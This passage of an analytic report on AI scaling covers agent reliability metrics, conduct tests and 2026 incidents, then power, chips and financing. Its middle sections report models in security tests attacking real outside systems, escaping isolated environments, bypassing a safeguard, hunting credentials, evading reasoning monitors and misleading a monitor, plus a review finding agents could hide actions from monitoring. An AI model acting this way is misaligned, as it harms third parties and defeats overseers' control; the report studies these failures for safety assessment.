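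Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was barely above that of older models, but the longer-term trend was upward. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months, about as fast as the 50% horizon. Newer models have therefore become more reliable on METR's software tasks of any given length, but the 80% horizon is not catching up with the 50% horizon.

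### Twelve measures of reliability

A time horizon doesn't measure how an agent behaves when given the same job again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) adapted ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures have serious consequences. The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest.

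Each model attempted every task on two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. Their twelve measures fall into four groups.

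| Property | What the team measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether success survives reworded instructions, new data formats and faulty tools | Most models already cope well with faults and new formats, and the newest cope somewhat better with rewording |
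| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and is higher for successes than for failures | A much better match overall, but on GAIA no better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks the task's rules, and how seriously | Markedly fewer violations |

The overall reliability score averages the first three properties. The team reports safety separately because a rare disaster can have little effect on an average. Under the team's formula, an agent that did severe harm in one task out of 100 and broke no other rules would still score 0.99 for safety.

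Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose substantially. Larger models were generally more robust, safer and better at judging their own chances of success, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their repeated runs differ more.

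The formula for consistent outcomes may also contribute. If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², so a model that always fails scores a perfect 1. Suppose an old agent always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the others. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 1. A new agent always solves the same five and solves each of the others in 60% of runs. Its accuracy is 80%, but its consistency is 0.52, about half the old agent's, even though it is at least as good on every task. Error-incoherence can rise with a model's ability for much the same reason.

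Higher accuracy has the opposite effect on the predictability score and raises it. An agent that knows it has a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0.75, while one that knows it has a 90% chance scores 0.91. The overall score therefore reflects accuracy as well as steadiness, so its slow rise is weaker evidence of a plateau than it first appears.

Agents that can solve a task often fail when they try it again, and on the GAIA benchmark their confidence is still not a reliable guide to which attempts failed. A customer can work around a mix of easy and hard tasks only by knowing which are which. Rabanser and colleagues point out that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant whose work a person checks, but not in an agent that works on its own.

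The study used one set of agent software for each benchmark and relied on an AI judge to find rule violations. Faults in 24 airline tasks also made agents look worse than they were. When the team removed those tasks, accuracy rose and predictability improved for nearly every agent, because errors in the answer key had caused confident, correct work to be marked wrong.

### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

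Conduct tests measure whether a model stays within the limits of its task. In September 2026, two sets of these tests compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and gave opposite results.

AISI ran simulations of cybersecurity work and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software it depends on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack unprompted on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and actions.

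Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own results. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models extremely hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a larger simulation covering 54,218 tasks. It produced 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol. Astra's cases included reading private messages and bypassing a safeguard. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

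Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI designed its cheating test after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its models attacked real systems, and it had also strengthened Astra's training in respecting restrictions. A model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning the general rule. In a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports its safety tests, OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

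AISI's rates count completed attacks, so they also can't show on their own whether Astra was more inclined than Sol to attack or simply better at it. If both models had started an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol had completed 21% of its attacks and Astra 97%, the rates would be almost exactly those that The Next Web gives.

A more capable model might also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning. Most of this evidence came from tests that instructed the models to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that they do so routinely. Even so, it makes a low number of warnings from these monitors somewhat less reassuring.

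### Attacks on real systems during tests

Most of the 2026 incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, for which developers remove some of the safeguards that customers' models have. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test in July and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

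AISI then disclosed an incident in its own tests involving 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The attempts came from only a few connected behaviours, so the count can't establish that Mythos 5 was eight times worse than Sol.

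AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off. Willison found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising given those conditions.

Anthropic has published the most detailed investigation, covering four incidents. In each, a Claude model in a security exercise was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. Four models did this across seven runs, each involving between 10 and 34 hours of work.

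In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After a fuller investigation, it decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents to the test set-up and to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when that could cause harm.

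### Drift, recklessness and opportunity

These attacks could have come from drift, a stable but unwanted tendency, greater opportunity to do harm, or a badly designed test. The explanations have different implications for scaling, and Anthropic's experiments help distinguish them.

Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve their assigned task throughout those long runs, though by means that nobody had approved. If they had drifted from their goal, they should have wandered away from the exercise.

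Mythos 5's tendency to go too far was also quite stable, which makes the error mostly bias rather than variance in the terms of the error-incoherence experiments. Anthropic restarted the model from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

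Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

One experiment does suggest something like drift. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding context, and they were much more likely than the model in the original run to interpret the results as signs of a real system. During that long run, the model may have formed a false belief that each new step reinforced. But the fresh copies also lacked the original instruction, which falsely stated that the model had no internet access, so the experiment can't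 separate the effect of that instruction from that of many hours of accumulated reasoning.

Drift over successive rounds of training looks less likely. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its RL transcripts, but the rate didn't increase during training. The rate has also generally fallen from one production model to the next, although Mythos 5 was an outlier.

The measured rate of misconduct depends heavily on how much opportunity a model has to misbehave. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But in a replica the company built of the Mythos 5 scenario, with no permitted solution and mixed signals about what was real, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Neither figure is the model's general rate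 of misconduct. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found the four incidents already known and nothing else as severe, but in most of those transcripts the model would have had no such opportunity.

A more capable model can also do more total harm even if it misbehaves less often. If a new model oversteps its limits half as often but does five times as much damage each time, the expected damage per task is 2.5 times as high. Its developer might then need stricter controls than before, even though the model behaves better.

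Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But better isolation would have prevented the harm without correcting the models. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims about a simulation misled the monitor too.

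### Newer models do better in the replica

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in the replica, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a new test. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to RL reduced these rates, but did not find a single root cause for the original problem.

The fall from 80% to 30% within a few months is strong evidence that misconduct need not rise with capability, but weaker evidence that the newer models are safe. Those models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the replica environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

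Rabanser and colleagues also found fewer rule violations in the most capable models from each provider, and Astra mostly did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests. AISI's finding about Astra is the main exception. Across these studies, models' conduct has usually improved when developers trained for it, but their consistency between runs has improved much less.

### How conduct slowed scaling

Models' conduct can limit scaling even while it improves, if developers decide that it isn't improving fast enough for the next model. This happened several times in 2026.

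OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra had played no part in the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The company stopped RL training of its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

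Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations as well.

These decisions were voluntary, and a less cautious developer with the same evidence could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to slow work on one of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026.

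OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

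The withheld release is the clearest case of instability cancelling a return to scale. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model but didn't release it to customers as planned. Any gain in capability would also be missing from the public scores that researchers use to track progress.

### How large the delay was

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all growth in training compute, which Epoch AI once estimated at fourfold to fivefold a year, the company would have had about 10% less compute than planned at any later date. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by 14 points a year, so 25 days of progress amounts to about one point. The actual loss was reduced because some smaller training continued during the August pause, but these estimates also leave out that the largest run waited longer than two weeks and that the security work disrupted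 other research.

Monitoring uses additional compute for as long as a model runs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. This affects training as well as serving customers, because RL requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. If those attempts were monitored, a fixed compute budget would cover about 17% fewer of them. Compute growth at the same rate would make up the loss in six or seven weeks.

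Pauses and monitoring at this level delay scaling but don't end it. They could become a serious limit if each generation needed longer pauses or a larger share of compute for monitoring. OpenAI expects the opposite, because it thinks models will soon do most of the security work. Two pauses in one year are too few to establish a trend either way.

### Training after October

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work to offline environments and using the company's strongest models to look for ways out of them.

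Those models discovered unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training, and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. More capable models made the old containment inadequate, but they also helped to find its weaknesses in days.

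Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities inside OpenAI, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

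By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after reviewing the agents' work since the July incident. We can't tell from this number whether conduct was getting worse, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI ran and how thoroughly it checked them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, presents containment, alignment tests and close monitoring as parts of a model's development from training to release. Some of the delay that began as an emergency measure has therefore become a routine part of building larger models.

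## Physical inputs: power, chips, time and money

Developers no longer publish how much compute their best models take to train, but satellite images, permits, chip sales and loan documents give a fairly good picture of the data centres they are building. Growth in training compute will probably slow before the end of the decade, though the supply of compute isn't running out.

### How much power fivefold growth requires

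The compute in a training run is a simple product:

training compute = power × energy efficiency × run length

Training compute in FLOP is power in watts (joules per second) times efficiency in FLOP per joule times run length in seconds, so the yearly growth factors of these three inputs multiply to give the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If chips do 1.34 times as many operations per joule each year and runs get 1.5 times as long, sustaining that growth requires power to grow by a factor of 5/(1.34 × 1.5), or about 2.5, each year. Once runs stop getting longer, the factor rises to 5/1.34, or about 3.7.

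Published estimates of these rates vary. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.26 a year for a broad set of chips and 1.40 for the leading ones. It estimates that run length grows by a factor of 1.26 to 1.5 a year, but expects growth of only 10% to 20% a year until 2030.

| Assumption | Compute | Efficiency | Run length | Power needed |
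|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates | 5 | 1.34 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Runs lengthen more slowly | 5 | 1.34 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Runs stop lengthening | 5 | 1.34 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Runs stop lengthening, slower compute growth | 4 | 1.34 | 1 | 3.0 |

Combining the extremes of the past rates gives growth in power draw of 1.9 to 3.1 times a year. Epoch AI directly measured growth of 2.2 times a year, and the largest runs drew more than 100 megawatts (MW) by 2025. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, forecasts that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW).

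The power used by a training run couldn't grow 3.7-fold a year for long. Starting from 100 MW, a single run would need 72 GW after five years, more than the roughly 50 GW that Epoch AI thinks plausible for all AI in the United States by 2030. So if runs stop getting longer, growth in compute is more likely to slow than growth in power is to speed up enough to compensate.

The efficiency term also depends on which number format developers use. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second for similar power when it handles numbers with half as many bits. New number formats have taken three to four years to spread widely, according to Epoch AI. A doubling over three and a half years multiplies efficiency by about 1.22 a year. If the 1.34 figure excludes this gain, continuing past growth in compute would require power to grow by a factor of only 2.0 a year during the switch. The gain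 ends when the switch is complete, and each further cut in precision makes accurate training harder.

Developers can also get a third more compute from the same hardware by raising their chips' useful output from 30% to 40% of the theoretical maximum, though they can't repeat that gain many times. In RL, the speed at which a model generates attempts depends heavily on how fast chips can read from memory. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting operations may therefore understate how fast the capacity for RL is growing.

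### What developers have built

Construction data provide a separate check on these rates. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency gain of 1.43 times a year, close to the rate for leading chips. If runs also get 1.5 times longer each year, the training compute that the largest site can support grows 4.9 times a year. Construction has therefore kept pace with fivefold growth, but only with the help of longer runs.

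Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It compiled these figures in mid-2026, so the last three rows were projections.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
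| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026, projected | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027, projected | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028, projected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest data center in November 2026. Between Colossus 2 and Hyperion, the projected size of the largest data center doubles only about every ten months. This may be an early sign of slower growth, or developers may just not have announced every site they will open by 2028.

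The owner of a large site may use it to serve customers rather than to train models, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The simplest method is to give each site part of every batch of training data, then have the sites exchange their proposed parameter updates before the next step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run split this way between about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. No single place has to supply all the power for a split run, but the total power needed stays the same.

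### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs have been the cheapest way to get more compute, since they need no extra chips. But runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer is committed to the chips and methods available when the run starts, and someone who starts later with better ones may overtake it.

Suppose two runs must finish on the same day, and the effective compute a developer can buy per day of training grows at a continuous rate r per year. A run of T years then delivers an amount proportional to

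T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T is 1/r. The best length is nine months if better chips, better methods and bigger budgets together multiply effective compute per day by 3.8 each year, and six months if they multiply it by 7.4.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, it uses a looser limit of one year, which it expects frontier runs to reach around March 2029. The timing is very uncertain, and Epoch AI gives one 90% range of February 2028 to November 2030 and another of 2026 to 2036.

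The paper attributes about a third of past growth in compute to longer training runs. By its own figures, compute grew by a factor of 4.8 a year and run length by a factor of 1.4, which makes the share closer to a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI also gives conflicting figures for how fast the computing power behind frontier runs has grown. One is 2.4 times a year, about the same as growth in the world's stock of Nvidia chips, while its fitted trend gives 3.2 times. The higher figure fits the other estimates better, because 3.2 × 1.4 is about 4.5. If it is right, the largest runs were already using a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever.

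If training runs stopped getting longer while power kept growing 2.5 times a year and efficiency 1.34 times, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.3. A tenfold increase would then take 23 months instead of 17, which is a real slowdown but far from a stop. The largest advances in language models came after an earlier slowdown. Epoch AI found that growth in frontier training compute slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018, possibly because researchers had used up the spare capacity of small clusters.

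### The case that power binds now

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2024, an average draw of 47 GW. It projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, or 108 GW. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres alone had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and it thinks more than 100 GW is plausible by 2030. Even though data centres don't always run at full capacity, that much AI capacity would leave little of the agency's projected electricity use for other data centres.

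The pressure is greatest in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Anthropic has estimated that AI there will need at least 50 GW by 2028.

*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, argues that the American grid has almost no room left. It defines spare capacity as the supply a grid operator can count on at the busiest times, minus peak demand and the reserve the operator must hold. By this measure, the country's total spare capacity is close to zero and turns negative by 2027. PJM, the largest US grid operator, already fell about 6.5 GW short in its auction for 2027–28, which secured a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%.

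New power plants can't fill the gap soon. The team expects the country to add about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, while data centre additions rise from 21 GW a year in 2026 to 84 GW a year in 2030. Solar panels and batteries add less dependable capacity than their size suggests, because many panels produce at the same hours and batteries run down. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect them now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

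Even a finished power plant has to wait for a grid connection. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress, which describes this as a shortage of connections, not of energy. Data centres also face queues, which S&P Global puts at six years or more in some important markets.

The demand figures may be too high. An addition of 84 GW in one year is far more than Epoch AI's rough figure for all American AI capacity in 2030, and S&P Global expects US demand from AI data centres to grow only about 19% a year. But the case for a shortage doesn't depend on the highest forecast, because 15 GW of new dependable supply wouldn't meet even the 2026 additions.

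### The case that power is a cost

Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate their own electricity. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators for AI, of which about 20 GW came in the second quarter of 2026. Buyers turned to rows of gas engines and fuel cells when large turbines were sold out.

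They claim that a developer can earn $100 billion a year by selling access to models that run on 1 GW of computing equipment. A power plant for a data centre of that size costs about $5 billion, so the revenue would pay for it in less than three weeks. At those prices, even a plant that costs twice as much would be worth buying if it opened a year earlier.

The $100 billion is far above what developers earn per gigawatt on average. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and annualised revenue of just over $25 billion in February 2026, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. If only a third of its capacity was serving customers, each gigawatt used for that earned about $40 billion. At $13 billion per gigawatt, the power plant costs nearly five months of revenue instead of three weeks. The argument still holds, because a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $30 billion to $50 billion and the power plant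 is a small part of that. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also found that chips and staff were the largest expenses in training.

Developers have made on-site power easier by accepting more interruptions. An isolated site has to buy spare generators to get the protection a grid provides when one plant fails. Meta aims to run many of its AI data centres only 99% of the time, which allows more than three and a half days of outages a year.

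Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to use on-site power by the end of 2026, a small fraction of what developers have ordered. Permit delays forced Oracle to switch one project to less polluting fuel cells, and a late pipeline also held up the project. For Colossus 2 in Tennessee, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Mississippi, which let its turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court.

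Power therefore already limits anyone who needs a large grid connection in the next two or three years, but for the richest developers it mostly adds cost and delay. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, and the record for single-site power has kept rising since. Power could become a tighter constraint if on-site plants are delayed as often as grid connections are.

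### Chips and memory

A factory, called a fab, etches processors onto silicon wafers. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring.

The scarcest of these inputs sets the number of finished chips. If the industry can make processors for 10 million chips, memory for 8 million and packaging for 6 million, it can ship only 6 million, and a new processor fab wouldn't help. SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, has forecast a shortage through 2030. The company can charge more when customers fear a shortage, so its forecast isn't neutral, but it also knows its own order book.

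So far the shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

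Demand for model output still exceeds the industry's capacity to produce it, and Epoch AI's figures show demand growing faster than capacity. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Why each step takes longer

Epoch AI's argument that lead times will slow compute depends on which of these inputs a developer has to expand.

| What the developer needs | Rough investment | Lead time |
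|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From this, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. On past trends, OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. Epoch AI was confident in the direction of the effect but not its size, and said the added delay might be as short as four months.

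Events have gone somewhat better for developers than the forecast assumed. The forecast put the opening of Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later data projects that the site will set a record in January 2028. Epoch AI (2025) also found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Spending hasn't slowed either. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute grew 2.2 times a year, and the company then planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

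None of this refutes the longer-range argument, because developers haven't yet reached the last row of the table. When they need whole new fabs, money alone won't get them chips the following year.

### Forecasts for 2030, compared with what exists

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, given limits on power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall". The last limit arises because each training step has to wait for signals to pass through the model and between chips. Adding chips doesn't remove that wait, so a run of fixed length can fit in only a limited number of steps.

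The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chip production looked like the biggest obstacles, as The Decoder reported at the time.

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is almost exactly what fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 would have produced. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of only about threefold a year, so the old forecast could come true even after runs stop getting longer.

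Existing hardware could support a much larger run than Grok 4's. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 30% of that speed, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents projected for Colossus 2 would deliver about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months, 16 times Grok 4's total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 28 million H100-equivalents for the same nine months, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The largest site would reach that size in spring 2029 if it keeps doubling every seven months, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every ten months, in which case the run would finish in 2031.

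PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another extrapolation, from April 2025, in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 GW. New Carlisle had about 1.1 GW in 2026. To reach 9 GW four years later, capacity would have to grow 1.7 times a year, well below the 2.3 times that developers have managed since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also judges that existing trends can continue to the end of the decade, unless investors lose confidence, regulation tightens, or chips or energy run short.

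Announced projects are weaker evidence than completed ones. Epoch AI projected that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, would exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026.

### Total compute and the share for training

A developer can increase training compute faster than its total compute by taking capacity from other uses. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If a developer's total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and it raises training's share from one third to two thirds, its training compute grows fivefold. It can't repeat this the next year, because training's share can't double again.

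AI companies also need compute for experiments, which produce the better methods that training depends on, and for inference, which produces revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked capacity. Moving chips from inference to training would have made both problems worse.

Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, faster than the world total. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

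This room for growth will run out within a few years. If two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's supply of chips. At the recent rate of 2.5 times a year, the slowdown would be about as large as the one that comes when training runs stop getting longer, and the two could happen at about the same time.

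### Who pays

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected that in the third quarter the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to keep building.

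The Information reports the view, from a discussion with executives at the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, that capital is the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that capacity costs $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, building the capacity that McKinsey projects for 2030 would cost around $7 trillion. The three cloud companies have much shorter track records than Microsoft or Google when raising money, so they reach the limit on capital sooner.

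Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that money is not the immediate limit for the leading AI companies. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt financing to the plan, mostly before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

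About $34.5 billion of this pays for TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom guarantees most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Google provides similar support for another $15.2 billion for five data centres.

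Lenders took some risk on Anthropic directly, but a supplier that profits from the sale backed 87% of the money for chips. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. Guarantees on that scale would expose the suppliers to the same danger as the lenders, since a fall in demand for AI would hurt their sales just as they had to cover their customers' debts.

Revenue eventually has to cover these costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about twice its annualised revenue that February, although its revenue has grown since. Developers also have to commit to capacity before they know how many customers they will have.

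Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, total investment would have to more than double each year to keep compute growing fourfold a year. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

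If investment stops rising, the stock of compute keeps growing, but more slowly. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled in a year, from 50 units to 150, and spending then stays flat while the compute each dollar buys rises by 30% a year. The next three years add 130, 169 and 220 units. The stock grows 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.5-fold, ending at more than four times its size when spending levelled off.

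Counts of gigawatts or chips can't show whether that compute will be worth buying. A finished data centre shows only that someone expected it to be profitable. Anthropic's TPU loans will provide a more direct test, but not soon. The chips arrive in about 16 stages, and lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, so most of the five years of lease payments still lie ahead.

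## Forecasts and expert judgement

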